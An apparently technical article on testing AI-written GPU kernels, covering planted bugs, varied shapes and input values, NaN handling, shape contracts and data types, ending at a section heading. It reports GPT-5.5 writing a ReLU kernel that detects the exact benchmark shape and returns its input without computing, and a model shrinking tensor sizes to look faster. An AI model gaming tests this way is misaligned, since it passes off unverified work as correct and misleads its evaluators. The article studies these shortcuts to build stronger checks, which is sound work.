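The per-kernel results show for which kernels the test shape mattered. The five formula mistakes are a missing ½ in GELU, a SiLU that uses sigmoid(2x) instead of sigmoid(x), a leaky ReLU with a slope of 0.1 instead of 0.01, and two normalizations without their square root. The last group is the three kernels that remain after subtracting the other groups from the totals.

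| Planted bug | Default mix | Boundary | Regular | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five formula mistakes | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 |
| Softmax in NumPy, empty slots leak into the sum | 2 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| Softmax in Triton, fill value 0 | 3 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| Attention, matrix multiplication and flash attention | 12 of 24 | 9 of 24 | 11 of 24 | 23 of 24 |

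Half of the planted bugs fail at every shape, so they can't help decide which shapes are best. The evidence for boundary shapes comes from the two Softmax kernels. Regular sizes missed both in all 16 runs, and more runs would not have helped, because rows of 128, 256 and 512 leave no empty slots.

The Triton Softmax failed 5 of 8 runs with boundary shapes (62%), probably because some boundary sizes can't expose the bug. If the block is the next power of two, a row of length 1 fills its block, so only two of the three boundary sizes can trigger a failure. That would give a failure rate of 67%. In the five-GPU study, the example candidate sizes are {1, 3, 7, 256, 1025}, and the bug should show mainly at 3 and 7, since the error at 1,025 is tiny. That would give 40%, and Sarkar observed 13 failures in 30 cases, or 43%. The shrunk shape also fits this explanation, because a kernel that failed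 at length 1 would probably have shrunk to length 1. However, Sarkar gives those five sizes only as an example, so the match could be a coincidence.

### Recall per run and recall per kernel

At 62% recall, the test would pass the Triton Softmax in more than a third of runs, but a gate normally rejects a kernel if any run fails. If each run fails with probability 5/8, the chance that all eight pass is (3/8)⁸, or about 0.04%. Even at the 25% recall that the default mix scored on the NumPy Softmax, the chance of at least one failure in eight runs is 90%.

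The strategies rank differently when counted by kernel. With the default mix, each of the ten wrong kernels failed at least two of its eight runs, so a gate would have rejected all ten despite a recall of 71%. Boundary shapes, with 78% recall, would have rejected nine or ten. Regular shapes would have missed at least the two Softmax kernels. The default mix and boundary shapes therefore differ little in practice, but leaving out boundary sizes altogether lets wrong kernels through.

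Counting runs also understates how often a gate would reject correct kernels. The fp16 strategy rejected 3 of 128 runs on correct kernels (2%), but all three were on the same operator. A gate that requires every run to pass would have rejected 1 of the 16 correct kernels (6%). With adversarial values, it would have rejected at least 15 of the 16.

### Small shapes can hide a bug

In a blocked matrix multiplication, the kernel computes part of each sum in every block and adds it to a running total. Sarkar's planted bug replaces the total instead of adding to it, so the result includes only the last block. For the row (1, 2, 3, 4), a column of four ones and blocks of two, the partial sums are 3 and 7, so the correct result is 10 but the buggy kernel returns 7. The bug has no effect when one block covers all of K, the dimension being summed over. With the row (1, 2) and a column of two ones,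 for example, both kernels return 3.

Sarkar's two preprints conflict on which values of K expose this bug. *Test-Input Generation for Tensor Programs* lists K = 1 as a size that exposes it and states that a test at K = 16 can't. *The Correctness Illusion* reports failures when K is greater than 1. K = 1 can't expose the bug, because the sum has only one term and replacing the total gives the same answer as adding to it. A test at K = 16 would miss the bug only if the block holds 16 elements or more, and neither preprint gives the block size. A safe test uses a K larger than any plausible block, such as 1,025.

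Attention divides its scores by √D, where D is the length of each query, and Sarkar's buggy version leaves out the division. At D = 1 the division changes nothing, and Sarkar records failures from D = 8 upward. A test that used only D = 1, 3 and 7 would probably miss the bug.

This may be why boundary shapes caught 9 of 24 runs on the attention and matrix-multiplication kernels, while the default mix caught 12 of 24. But the preprint gives boundary sizes only for a dimension called H, so K and D may not have shrunk, and a gap of three runs could easily be chance. Still, the arithmetic for K = 1 and D = 1 holds regardless of these results. A test needs some sizes below the block size and some well above it, which favors the default mix over the boundary sizes that Sarkar recommends.

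### How far the numbers can be trusted

Eight runs per kernel and strategy are too few to estimate failure rates precisely. A kernel that fails 5 of 8 runs could plausibly have a true failure rate anywhere from about 25% to 90%. Boundary shapes produced 62 failures and the default mix produced 57, but chance alone often produces a larger difference. The finding that Softmax never failed at regular sizes is more reliable, because the block arithmetic predicts it.

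Sarkar alone wrote or selected the kernels, planted the bugs, built the tool that looks for them and chose its candidate sizes. A tool designed with particular mistakes in mind will tend to find those mistakes. Sarkar acknowledges this limit and proposes running the tool on kernels from KernelBench next.

KernelBench's fixed-shape test missed 17% of the rule-generated mistakes that Du and colleagues planted, while Sarkar's fixed-shape check missed all nine wrong kernels in the original set. Sarkar chose bugs to show that such a check can fail, so those results don't measure how often it does.

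### A wrong loop that needs different values

Some faulty loops can be exposed at the timed shape by changing the input values, so a new shape isn't always necessary. *The Output-Space Hypothesis* (Biberstein, Devietti and Naik, 2026) examined 6,988 AI-written CUDA solutions to KernelBench's Level 2 tasks that had passed the benchmark's test. Its tool, DIRIGO, picks one element of the output, traces which inputs can affect it, and uses a solver to check whether any values of those inputs make the kernel and the reference disagree. It found 600 solutions (8.6%) that were wrong at the same shape the benchmark had tested.

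One of the 600 kernels was written for a task that runs a convolution, takes the minimum across 16 channels, sums the results along a column of 64 values and applies GELU. It sums the column by repeatedly folding it in half, but the loop stops one step early, so the result includes only half of the column.

On KernelBench's random inputs, the smallest of 16 channels is nearly always negative, and both the full sum and the half sum are far below zero. GELU returns almost exactly 0 for strongly negative numbers, so the two results are nearly identical. Biberstein and colleagues simulated 400,000 output elements and found a maximum difference of 0.0005 between the kernel and the reference. A difference of that size passes at the original tolerance of 0.01 but would fail at v0.1's tolerance of 0.0001.

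A different shape might also expose this bug, if the kernel accepts one. With a single channel there is no minimum to take, so the sums would be around zero, where GELU does not flatten them, and the missing half would be visible in the output. A taller column would make the bug even harder to detect, because the sums would be more negative. At the original shape, inputs that make the sums positive are enough to expose it.

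## Why must the input values vary as well?

GPT-5.5's ReLU kernel, which had a 374-fold speedup, passes a test at any shape as long as the inputs aren't negative. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest alone. The KernelBench task draws a 4,096 × 393,216 matrix of values between 0 and 1, so the correct output equals the input. According to Zhang and colleagues, GPT-5.5's code returns the input without computing anything if it has exactly 4,096 rows and 393,216 columns. For any other size it calls a proper CUDA kernel, so a test at a new shape runs only that kernel and does not reveal the shortcut.

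Negative inputs at the timed shape expose the shortcut. If every input is negative, the correct output is all zeros, but the shortcut returns values as low as −1, an error of up to 1.0. Zhang and colleagues call the shortcut deliberate, because the size check matches the test exactly and the fallback works at every other size. The model could see the size and range of the inputs in its prompt. The code can't show why GPT-5.5 wrote the shortcut, but a correctness gate should reject it whatever the reason.

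Drawing more inputs from the same range doesn't expose errors that appear only outside it. Du and colleagues point out that deleting a ReLU changes nothing when every input is positive, so no random seed can reveal the deletion. Their second example is Softmax. A numerically stable Softmax subtracts the largest value in the row before taking exponentials, because exp(x) overflows fp32 when x exceeds about 88.7. A kernel without this step never overflows when every input is below 1.

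A check against the hardware limit would also have caught this kernel. On an H100, the reference takes 6.97 ms, so a kernel 374 times faster would take about 0.019 ms. Reading the 6.4 GB input and writing an output of the same size takes at least 3.8 ms at the chip's peak memory speed. A shortcut that saved less time could still take longer than that minimum, and only testing with different input values would expose it.

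### Four transforms of the same input

Zhang and colleagues built a hidden test suite that keeps each task's shape and multiplies its inputs by four constants:

| Transform | Values from 0 to 1 become | Bugs it targets |
|---|---|---|
| ×1 | 0 to 1 | Ordinary mistakes |
| ×3 | 0 to 3 | Overflow in exponentials, rounding errors that build up in sums |
| ×0.01 | 0 to 0.01 | Logarithms of tiny numbers, division by a tiny variance |
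| ×−1 | −1 to 0 | Missing or skipped code for negative inputs |

A kernel must pass all four tests to count as correct, but the harness times it only on the original inputs. The transforms apply to floating-point tensors but not to integer tensors or single-number parameters. Zeros stay zero, so a triangular or sparse matrix keeps its pattern. The researchers kept the shapes fixed because they consider it legitimate to tune a kernel to one shape.

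*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* describes a KernelBench task that computes relu(x − 2). For inputs between 0 and 1, x − 2 is always negative, so the correct output is all zeros and a kernel that writes zeros passes. Shrinking or negating the inputs doesn't change this. Multiplying them by 3 makes about a third of the outputs positive, so that kernel fails.

The transforms are mild, however. When a task feeds uniform inputs directly into an exponential, ×3 raises the largest possible result only from about 2.7 to about 20, far below overflow. The suite also misses the Softmax kernel that returns all zeros, because at a row length of 393,216 the largest correct output stays below 0.00001 under all four transforms, and the suite's tolerance is 0.001. If the original inputs are all positive, no transform mixes positive and negative values in the same tensor.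 A ReLU kernel could then pass all four tests by checking only the first element and returning the input if it is positive or zeros if it is negative.

Some transformed inputs make the reference itself fail. Zhang and colleagues ran the reference on all 1,000 combinations of task and transform and dropped the two that produced an error, an infinity or NaN: problem 90 under ×3 and problem 98 under ×−1. They don't explain either failure, but the first is probably an overflow in Level 1's cumulative product, which multiplies up to 32,768 numbers. The natural logarithm of a uniform number between 0 and 3 averages about 0.1, so the running product tends to grow and would pass fp32's largest value, about 3.4 × 10³⁸, after roughly 900 elements.

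### What the suite caught

Zhang and colleagues counted a problem as affected if at least one of seven models wrote a kernel that passed on the standard inputs but failed on a transformed one. The hidden tests alone affected 29 of the 250 problems (11.6%), 26 of them in Level 1. Another 6 problems (2.4%) were affected both by the hidden tests and by a separate change to the timing baseline. That change speeds up the PyTorch reference by allowing TF32, a faster mode for matrix multiplication, and doesn't affect whether a kernel is correct. The 11.6% is a share of problems, so it doesn't measure how often any one model writes such a kernel.

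With the original timing baseline, the hidden tests lowered GPT-5.5's average speedup on Level 1 from 1.37 to 1.17. The average is a geometric mean over about 100 problems, so one extreme result can move it noticeably. Replacing the ReLU kernel's speedup of 374 with 1 would lower the average from 1.37 to about 1.29, so the rest of the drop must come from other kernels. The timing change then lowered the average to 0.90. On Level 2, where matrix multiplication dominates, the timing change lowered it from 1.67 to 0.88, and the hidden tests then lowered it only to 0.85.

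Negation caught the most failures for every model and at every level. About 30% of the failures it caught also appeared under scaling by 3 or 0.01, so the transforms find mostly different bugs. Zhang and colleagues show the failure rates for each transform only in a chart, without exact counts.

The ×3 and ×0.01 transforms caught fewer kernels, but those tended to have numerical mistakes rather than shortcuts. One of GPT-5.5's kernels for Level 2 includes a group normalization, which subtracts the mean of each group and divides by its standard deviation. To avoid a second pass over the data, the kernel computes the variance as the mean of the squares minus the square of the mean. When these two terms are nearly equal, fp32 rounding can erase the difference between them. For a group containing 10,000 and 10,001, the true variance is 0.25. But near 100 million, fp32 can represent only every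 eighth whole number, so both terms round to 100,010,000 and the kernel gets 0.

The kernel's error was below 0.0001 on the standard inputs, but it rose to 0.236 when the inputs were multiplied by 3 and to 0.089 when they were multiplied by 0.01. Zhang and colleagues attribute both errors to the variance formula. That explanation fits the 0.01 case better, because tripling the values multiplies both terms of the formula by nine and leaves their relative size unchanged. The kernel applies a nonlinear function before the normalization, which may account for some of the error in the tripled case.

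### How much of the gain came from the inputs

Zhang and colleagues also used a tighter tolerance than KernelBench's original one. To separate the effect of the new inputs from that of the tolerance, Du and colleagues ran the suite on 8,215 planted mistakes. The suite detected 8.5 percentage points more of them than KernelBench's own test, with 4.0 points coming from the new inputs and 4.5 from the tighter tolerance.

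The inputs add little because they change only the size and sign of the values. Tests that use them still miss some indexing mistakes and mistakes that depend on the shape, such as those in the code for leftover elements.

Du and colleagues then chose inputs for each problem using their record of which input exposes which mistake. Two inputs per problem detected 98.0% of the mistakes in Levels 1 and 2, compared with 83.1% for KernelBench's five random ones. The figure was 94.8% when they chose the inputs using half of the mistakes and tested them on the other half. One of the two inputs was usually an ordinary random tensor, and the other targeted a specific weakness. Ordinary random inputs are still necessary because 90 mistakes showed up only on them. If most of a tensor is zero, a kernel that reads the wrong element usually reads another zero and still gets the right answer.

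### Shapes and values together

The ReLU shortcut and the Softmax that fills empty slots with 0 need opposite tests. This table shows what each test should find, assuming that the Softmax's timed shape fills its blocks exactly and that the correct kernel accepts other shapes. No study has run exactly this comparison, so the entries are predictions based on how the kernels work.

| Kernel | New shapes only | New values at the timed shape | Both |
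|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU shortcut | Passes | Fails on negative inputs | Fails |
| Softmax with fill value 0 | Fails when slots are empty | Passes | Fails |
| Correct kernel | Passes | Passes | Passes |

The last column is right only if the test includes new values at the timed shape. A harness that tests negative numbers only on small tensors will accept the ReLU shortcut, because the shortcut uses the proper kernel on those tensors. The simplest fix is to run every value transform at every shape. With four shapes and four transforms, that takes 16 runs, compared with 8 if the harness varies them separately.

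*CompoundingKernel (2026)* describes a system that repeatedly improves its own kernels. After a kernel passes the benchmark's own test, the system also tests it at sizes the benchmark doesn't use and on extreme or structured values. It runs these extra tests only on kernels that become the best of their run. That saves time and still covers the most suspicious kernels, since a shortcut usually makes a kernel unusually fast.

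### Which distribution does KernelBench use?

KernelBench v0.1 includes a function called `rand_mix`, which draws test values from several distributions. The user can pick one or let the function choose at random. The announcement by Stanford Scaling Intelligence lists these:

| Distribution | Values |
|---|---|
| Normal | Mean 0, standard deviation 1 |
| Uniform | Between −1 and 1 |
| Laplace | Centred on 0, with more extreme values than the normal |
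| Exponential | Positive only |
| Lognormal | Positive only, with a few very large values |

`rand_mix` is optional, and sources disagree about which distribution the tasks' inputs come from without it. According to the announcement, the default is the normal `torch.randn`. But Zhang and colleagues reproduce the ReLU task with the uniform `torch.rand`, and Du and colleagues also describe the official inputs as uniform. The ReLU shortcut is evidence for uniform inputs, because about half of all normal values are negative and the shortcut would have failed on them.

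Both distributions appear in copies of the benchmark. In an archive kept by Sakana AI, a task that multiplies matrices, adds a bias and applies ReLU draws its inputs with `torch.randn`. Reading each task's input function is safest, since a result on one task may not carry over to another.

`rand_mix` would probably catch the ReLU shortcut, but a single draw might miss it because two of its five distributions, the exponential and lognormal, never produce a negative value. If the function picks each distribution with equal probability, the shortcut passes one draw 40% of the time and five independent draws about 1% of the time.

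Lognormal inputs can also expose the wrong Softmax kernels at the timed shape. About 3.6 in every million lognormal values exceed 88.7, so roughly three in four rows of 393,216 elements would contain one. A Softmax that doesn't subtract the row's maximum would overflow on those rows. The largest value in a row is usually well above the rest, so its correct output is close to 1, and a kernel that returns all zeros fails by a wide margin.

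### When harsh values reject correct kernels

Large values can also make two correct kernels disagree. Suppose a kernel adds 10,000,000, 0.4 and −10,000,000 in that order in fp32. Near ten million, fp32 can store only whole numbers, so 10,000,000 + 0.4 rounds to 10,000,000 and the total is 0. A kernel that adds the two large numbers first gets 0.4. Both orders are valid, but the results differ by far more than KernelBench's tolerance, which depends on the size of the result.

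Du and colleagues found that a correct kernel summing 4,096 terms began to exceed KernelBench's original tolerance of 0.01 when they multiplied inputs of mixed sign by about 300. Much larger inputs stayed within the tolerance if they all had the same sign, because the result and the allowed error grew with them. The ×3 transform stays well below the limit.

They also rebuilt a random tester from Sarkar's description, with values spread over six orders of magnitude, and it rejected correct kernels 107 times. Sarkar had not released the code, so the original may behave differently. Du and colleagues made a similar mistake when they first guessed that the suite by Zhang and colleagues multiplied normal inputs by 10,000, which led to false rejects. A harness should therefore first run a known-correct kernel on each input and discard the input if that kernel fails.

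A kernel compared with itself can't be wrongly rejected for rounding differently from a reference. Vedadi Gargary and colleagues test synchronization by comparing repeated runs of the same kernel on ten families of inputs, including sparse tensors, numbers that cancel and ties between equal values. They argue that uniform random data can miss branches in the code and leave unusual cases of floating-point arithmetic untested.

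### Zeros, infinities and NaN

Some values cause errors because of how computers store numbers.

| Input | Example of a mistake it exposes |
|---|---|
| Zero | A normalization divides a row of zeros by its own size and returns NaN because it leaves out the small constant that prevents 0/0 |
| Subnormal (in fp32, a nonzero number closer to zero than about 10⁻³⁸) | A kernel treats it as zero, so dividing it by itself gives NaN instead of 1 |
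| Large enough to overflow | Softmax of (100, 100) returns NaN instead of (0.5, 0.5) because both exponentials are infinite |
| Infinity | A sigmoid written as exp(x)/(1 + exp(x)) returns NaN at +∞ instead of 1 |
| NaN | A ReLU written with CUDA's `fmaxf` returns 0, because `fmaxf` ignores NaN, while PyTorch returns NaN |

The right input values depend on the operation. *AutoKernel* tests Softmax on rows of large identical values, matrix multiplication on values of very different magnitudes, and normalization on inputs with almost no variance. All of these inputs are finite.

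When an input contains infinities or NaN, the usual tolerance rule doesn't work. NaN does not equal anything, including itself, so a simple comparison rejects a kernel that correctly returns NaN. This is how one of Sarkar's input strategies came to reject 94% of its runs on correct kernels. A better rule, close to the one in *A Contract-Grade Verifier for LLM-Generated GPU Kernels*, has four steps:

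1. Run the reference. If it fails with an error, discard the input and don't count it against the kernel.
2. Require NaN at exactly the positions where the reference has NaN.
3. Require infinities at the same positions and with the same signs.
4. Compare the remaining numbers using the tolerance.

PyTorch's `allclose` function covers steps 2 to 4 if the user turns on its `equal_nan` option, which is off by default.

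The rule can still hide errors if the input contains too many NaNs. One NaN in a Softmax row makes the correct output NaN for the whole row. If 5% of the elements are NaN, a row of 256 has about a two-in-a-million chance of containing none. A kernel that returns NaN everywhere would pass. A test should place a few special values at known positions and check that most of the reference's output is still finite.

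### Is it a bug to replace NaN with a number?

In an audit of 2,638 Triton kernels that another system had already accepted, *A Contract-Grade Verifier for LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* found that 868 handled infinities or NaN differently from the reference. This was the most common failure in the audit, affecting 34.2% of the kernels the test applied to. Another 23.6% returned wrong values when the inputs included zeros, very large numbers or very small ones.

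It is debatable whether the NaN failures are serious. The kernels may not have been meant to accept such inputs. Many optimized kernels give up correct handling of unusual inputs for speed, and a test that includes those inputs may reject code that works in normal use. The preprint argues that each kernel is presented as a replacement for a particular PyTorch module, so it should do what that module does, and that NaN is a useful warning during training. In one of the preprint's own training runs, a faulty parameter made the model's state blow up, and a NaN near step 250 revealed the problem. A kernel that turned the NaN into an ordinary number would have hidden the problem.

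The 34.2% may also be specific to one collection of kernels. The same preprint tested 213 CUDA kernels from Sakana AI's archive and reports that 43 had faults unrelated to numerical precision, none involving infinities or NaN. A harness could report NaN failures separately so users who don't need correct NaN handling can ignore them.

*Kernel Contracts (2026)* proposes a way to specify what a kernel must do, including a policy for NaN and infinity that each kernel declares in advance. A kernel can pass these values through to every output that depends on them or mask them in a documented way, but replacing them silently breaks the contract. For a KernelBench task, the reference implementation already sets the policy, so the four-step rule is enough.

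A mismatch on subnormal numbers is a weaker reason to reject a kernel, because programmers often tell the GPU to treat these numbers as zero to save time. In the audit, 9.3% of kernels differed from the reference on subnormal numbers, but the preprint left these differences out of its main count because they may be deliberate.

A proof can be stricter than any test of outputs. *Proving LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Correct and Safe (2026)* reports that GPT-5-fast used `fmaxf` to find the largest value in each Softmax row. The reference's maximum returns NaN if the row contains one, so the checker rejected all five of the model's attempts. But the NaN would still enter the row's sum of exponentials and make every output in that row NaN. A test that compared only the final outputs would probably accept the kernel, and that would be the right decision for most users.

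## Should a kernel that works at only one shape be rejected?

Zhang and colleagues keep every test shape fixed so that kernels written for one size can pass. Lange and colleagues treat the single fixed size as a weakness of KernelBench and check their own kernels at several sizes. Many fast kernels count as correct under the first rule but not under the second.

### What a fixed size makes possible

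Zhang and colleagues defend their choice with the example of a kernel that GPT-5.5 wrote for problem 92 of Level 2. The task runs a convolution with 64 output channels, applies four more steps, then combines the channels with LogSumExp, the logarithm of a sum of exponentials. The kernel's loop covers exactly 64 channels. Because this number is fixed at compile time, the compiler can *unroll* the loop, writing out all 64 passes in sequence with no counter to update. It can also keep the intermediate values in registers, the GPU's fastest memory.

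This kernel ran 2.2 times as fast as PyTorch. Zhang and colleagues argue that a variable-length loop would lose much of the gain, but they don't time one. Some of the speedup comes from doing all the steps after the convolution in a single pass, and a variable-length loop could do that too.

Su, Li and colleagues (2025), in *CUDA-L2*, measured how much a size-dependent choice can matter. They trained a language model to write fp16 matrix-multiplication kernels for NVIDIA's A100. Each block of threads computes one rectangular tile of the output, so the tile's height normally has to divide the number of rows. For an output of 8,192 rows, programmers usually choose a height of 64, 128 or 256. The model chose 160 and padded the input with zeros to 8,320 rows, which divide evenly into 52 tiles and add 1.6% to the work.

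| Tile height | Speedup over NVIDIA's auto-tuned library kernel |
|---|---|
| 128 | 0.4% |
| 160 | 15.2% |
| 256 | −15.7% |

The best tile height also grew with the number of rows in the matrix, from about 60 for 256 rows or fewer to about 160 for more than 4,000. A kernel with one tile height for all sizes would therefore be slower than necessary at many of them.

### What goes wrong at other sizes

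GPT-5.5's kernel for problem 92 stops early if there are fewer than 64 channels, but it ignores any channels beyond 64. If 128 zeros enter the LogSumExp step, the correct result is log 128, or 4.85, but the kernel returns log 64, or 4.16. Someone who widened the network would get wrong numbers with no error message.

Lange and colleagues argue that a benchmark with one input configuration is unsuitable for finding general-purpose kernels, because real applications use many shapes. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* also lists unvaried tensor shapes among KernelBench's flaws. Lange and colleagues' benchmark, robust-kbench, has a file of test sizes for each task. The file for the backward pass of a linear layer lists batch sizes of 64 and 4, input sizes of 128 and 4,096 features, and output sizes of 10 and 4,096 features. A kernel must match PyTorch across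 different sizes, initial weights and random seeds.

They also timed optimized kernels at shapes not used during optimization. Kernels for layer normalization and for a linear layer followed by ReLU lost speed at those shapes, while kernels for a block of the ResNet image model kept their advantage. A correctness gate can't detect this specialization, because a kernel can return the right answer at every size and still be fast at only a few.

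*CUDA-L1* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trained a model on KernelBench tasks with a speedup reward, and its kernels drew a similar complaint. A user wrote on its Hugging Face page that even kernels that win at specific shapes "fall behind expert-optimized kernels in the general case". The user had re-tested five problems, and most of the comment is about weak baselines and faulty timing. It gives no measurements at other shapes, so it is weaker evidence than the timings by Lange and colleagues.

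### How libraries combine special and general kernels

Libraries can serve many sizes because they contain many kernels. Host code called a *dispatcher* checks the size and dtype of the inputs and launches a suitable kernel. PyTorch's `torch.matmul` works this way and passes fp16 products to cuBLAS, NVIDIA's matrix library, which chooses an algorithm by its own rules. A lower-level NVIDIA library, cuBLASLt, lets programmers see the candidate algorithms and choose one themselves. Since `torch.matmul` accepts any two matrices with compatible sizes, some kernel has to handle the sizes that no specialized kernel covers.

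A language model could write a small dispatcher for problem 92:

```
if channels == 64:
    run the unrolled kernel
else:
    run a general kernel
```

At 64 channels, this program is almost as fast as the specialized kernel alone, because the host needs very little time to compare two numbers. The general kernel can be slow, and can even use PyTorch's own operators if the benchmark allows them. Tests at other shapes can therefore penalize a missing fallback without penalizing specialization. Adding the fallback requires some extra code but barely slows the program at the timed shape.

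GPT-5.5's ReLU shortcut has the same structure, so a size check alone is not evidence of cheating. The harness has to test the special branch at the size that triggers it.

A simpler option is to add one line that stops with an error when the number of channels isn't 64. A harness could try other shapes and accept either the right output or an error. It would reject GPT-5.5's kernel for problem 92 as written, but accept it if the model added that line.

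### A thousand sizes with a kernel for each

Su and colleagues let M, N and K each take ten values from 64 to 16,384 and report a separate best kernel for each of the 1,000 combinations. They chose the range to cover the matrix sizes in open models such as Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek.

Their correctness test avoids a tolerance:

1. A memory checker looks for reads and writes outside the kernel's own arrays.
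2. The harness fills both matrices with random zeros and ones. Each output element then counts the positions where both factors are 1, so it is a whole number.
3. A CPU computes the reference in fp32.
4. The kernel must match the reference exactly wherever the correct value is below 2,048, because fp16 can store every whole number in that range. The harness ignores larger values.
5. The harness repeats the test with new random matrices and rejects the kernel if any run fails.

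The right share of ones in the input matrices depends on K. At K = 16,384, matrices that are half ones give outputs around 4,096, and the harness would ignore nearly all of them. With a quarter ones, the outputs are around 1,024 and the harness checks them all. Requiring an exact match can expose a single missing term, which a relative tolerance would hide in a sum this long. However, these inputs don't test negative numbers or fractions.

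To measure speed, Su and colleagues run the kernel and a baseline in random order for at least 30 seconds after a 10-second warm-up, then average the speedups. These are the results when the runs follow one another without pauses:

| Baseline | Average speedup | Sizes at which the new kernel was faster |
|---|---|---|
| `torch.matmul` | 22.0% | 902 of 1,000 |
| cuBLAS | 19.2% | 878 |
| cuBLASLt, the library's first suggestion | 16.8% | 913 |
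| cuBLASLt, the fastest of up to 100 candidates | 11.4% | 793 |

With random pauses between runs, as on a server that waits for requests, the average speedups ranged from 15.9% to 28.7%. The developers took all of these measurements themselves, on one type of GPU. The new kernels were not faster than the strongest baseline at 207 sizes, and a dispatcher could use NVIDIA's kernels for those sizes.

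The evaluation covers many sizes, but it doesn't show that any one kernel works at more than one of them. Every size is also a multiple of 64, and Su and colleagues describe no fallback for other sizes. A matrix with 1,000 rows could be padded to 1,024, which adds only 2.4% more rows. One with 9,000 rows would need padding to 12,288, which adds 37%, so the library kernel would probably be better.

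### The contract that tasks leave out

An *input contract* specifies the inputs a kernel must handle correctly. KernelBench's tasks don't include one. The `Model` class in a task often accepts many sizes, but the functions next to it set a single size.

Zhang and colleagues audited 453 kernels that had passed their hidden tests and still beat PyTorch. They asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 to judge each one, and both models flagged the same six. Two of the six had fixed sizes, one for problem 92 and one for a vision transformer in Level 3. The transformer kernel's loops cover exactly 128 elements. The transformer's class sets that dimension to 512 by default, but the test configuration changes it to 128.

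The judges had been told to consider whether a kernel is correct for arbitrary inputs, not just the tested shapes, so they called both kernels hacks. Zhang and colleagues overruled them because the kernels are correct for the configuration in the task. The two sides agreed about what the code does and disagreed only about which sizes it must handle.

Error rates also depend on which shapes a kernel is required to support. According to Zhang and colleagues, *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* used test cases written by a language model to estimate that KernelBench overstates correctness on Level 1 by 31%. If any of those cases used a new shape, a fixed-size kernel would have failed it and been counted as wrong.

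Li and colleagues' training prompt comes closer to a contract. It tells the model to match the reference exactly and to leave the batch size and dimensions unchanged, because they had caught their model shrinking these numbers to make its code look faster. The prompt doesn't settle whether a kernel must also work at other sizes.

### One task under three contracts

Suppose the task is to add up each row of a matrix, and the harness times it on rows of 4,096 elements. Three kernels solve it in different ways. The *fixed* kernel always adds 4,096 elements. The *block* kernel adds elements in groups of 64 and rounds the number of groups down. The *general* kernel rounds up and skips positions beyond the end of the row. If every element is 1, they return:

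| Row length | Correct sum | Fixed | Block | General |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 4,096 | 4,096 | 4,096 | 4,096 |
| 8,192 | 8,192 | 4,096 | 8,192 | 8,192 |
| 100 | 100 | Wrong: reads past the row | 64 | 100 |

Which of them a gate should reject depends on the contract:

| Contract | Row lengths the gate can use | Kernels it rejects |
|---|---|---|
| 4,096 only | 4,096 | None |
| Any multiple of 64 from 64 to 16,384 | Multiples such as 64, 128, 4,032, 4,160 and 16,384 | Fixed |
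| Any length from 1 to 16,384 | Those, plus lengths such as 1, 63, 65, 100 and 4,097 | Fixed and block |

All three contracts allow any input values at length 4,096, so a shortcut like the ReLU one is invalid under each of them. Under the multiple-of-64 contract, rejecting a kernel because it fails at length 100 would be a mistake. That contract also needs a positive minimum length, because zero is a multiple of 64 and a kernel might otherwise have to handle empty rows.

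The multiple-of-64 contract keeps much of the benefit of specialization because the compiler can still unroll the inner loop over 64 elements, and only the number of groups varies. A caller with other sizes can pad the rows with zeros, which lengthens a row of 100 elements by 28% but a row of 4,100 by only 1.5%.

If the model chooses which shapes its kernel must support and the reward counts only speed, training will favor the narrowest range, since narrowing the range can only make the kernel easier to speed up. It is safer for the benchmark to state the required shapes in the task, where the model can read them before writing any code.

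### Timing at several shapes

Lange and colleagues check correctness at several sizes but report speedups for only one input setting, so even their benchmark doesn't reward speed at other sizes. A harness could instead time the kernel at several shapes drawn from the declared range.

This reduces the reward for recognizing one shape. A kernel might be 374 times as fast as the reference at one size, as the ReLU shortcut was, and only match the reference at every other size. If the harness times eight sizes including that one, the arithmetic mean speedup is still 47.6, but the geometric mean is 2.1 and the median is 1. If it draws eight different sizes at random from 1,000, it includes that size in only 0.8% of evaluations. A shortcut that works at every size would keep its full advantage, so the harness still has to vary the input values.

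Timing a kernel at many shapes also removes most of the reward for honest specialization. Suppose the kernel for problem 92 had a general fallback as fast as PyTorch, and the harness timed it at 16 channel counts, including 64. Its geometric mean speedup would drop from 2.2 to 1.05, and a kernel that is 1.2 times as fast everywhere would score higher. Someone who only runs 64 channels would get the slower kernel. The timed sizes should therefore resemble the sizes people use. *GenAI for Systems* (2026) describes FlashInfer-Bench, which does this by taking its test cases from traces of deployed inference systems, with irregular batch sizes and changing shapes. If the list of common sizes is short, a model could also write an unrolled kernel for each and add a dispatcher.

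Hiding the timed shape from the model is another way to stop it from recognizing that shape. Zhang and colleagues removed the exact sizes and input values from the prompts of four tasks on which models had exploited them, and the new kernels no longer had the same faults. But Zhang and colleagues consider this information essential for fast kernels, and Lange and colleagues found that adding the input shape to the prompt can improve speed.

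At the 40 seconds Su and colleagues spend on each comparison, timing eight sizes takes more than five minutes per kernel, and timing all 1,000 takes about 11 hours. Very small sizes aren't worth timing because launching the kernel takes up too much of the measured time, but a harness can still check correctness on them.

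## What changes with the data type and the memory layout?

A kernel that works at every size can still fail when the same values are stored in a different data type or memory layout. KernelBench tests each task with only one data type and one memory layout. Sarkar notes that benchmarks for model-written kernels rarely test fp16 or bf16 when a task lists fp32, so they miss errors that occur only in the 16-bit formats.

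### Range and precision

A floating-point number is scientific notation in binary. Some of its bits hold the digits, and others hold the exponent, which sets the scale. bf16 has as many exponent bits as fp32, but fewer bits for digits. fp16 is also a 16-bit format, but it uses more of its bits for digits and so covers a smaller range.

| Format | Exponent bits | Digit bits | Largest value | Next number after 1 | Holds every whole number up to |
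|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| fp32 | 8 | 23 | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 1.00000012 | 16,777,216 |
| fp16 | 5 | 10 | 65,504 | 1.00098 | 2,048 |
| bf16 | 8 | 7 | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 1.0078 | 256 |

An fp16 kernel can therefore overflow on numbers that bf16 handles easily, and a bf16 kernel can lose small differences that fp16 keeps.

fp16 also runs out of room near zero. It rounds anything below about 0.00000003 to zero, including the 0.00000001 that some normalization kernels add to a denominator to avoid dividing by zero. A kernel that does all its arithmetic in fp16 then divides 0 by 0 on a row of zeros and returns NaN. The same code returns zeros in fp32 or bf16.

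### A total that stops growing

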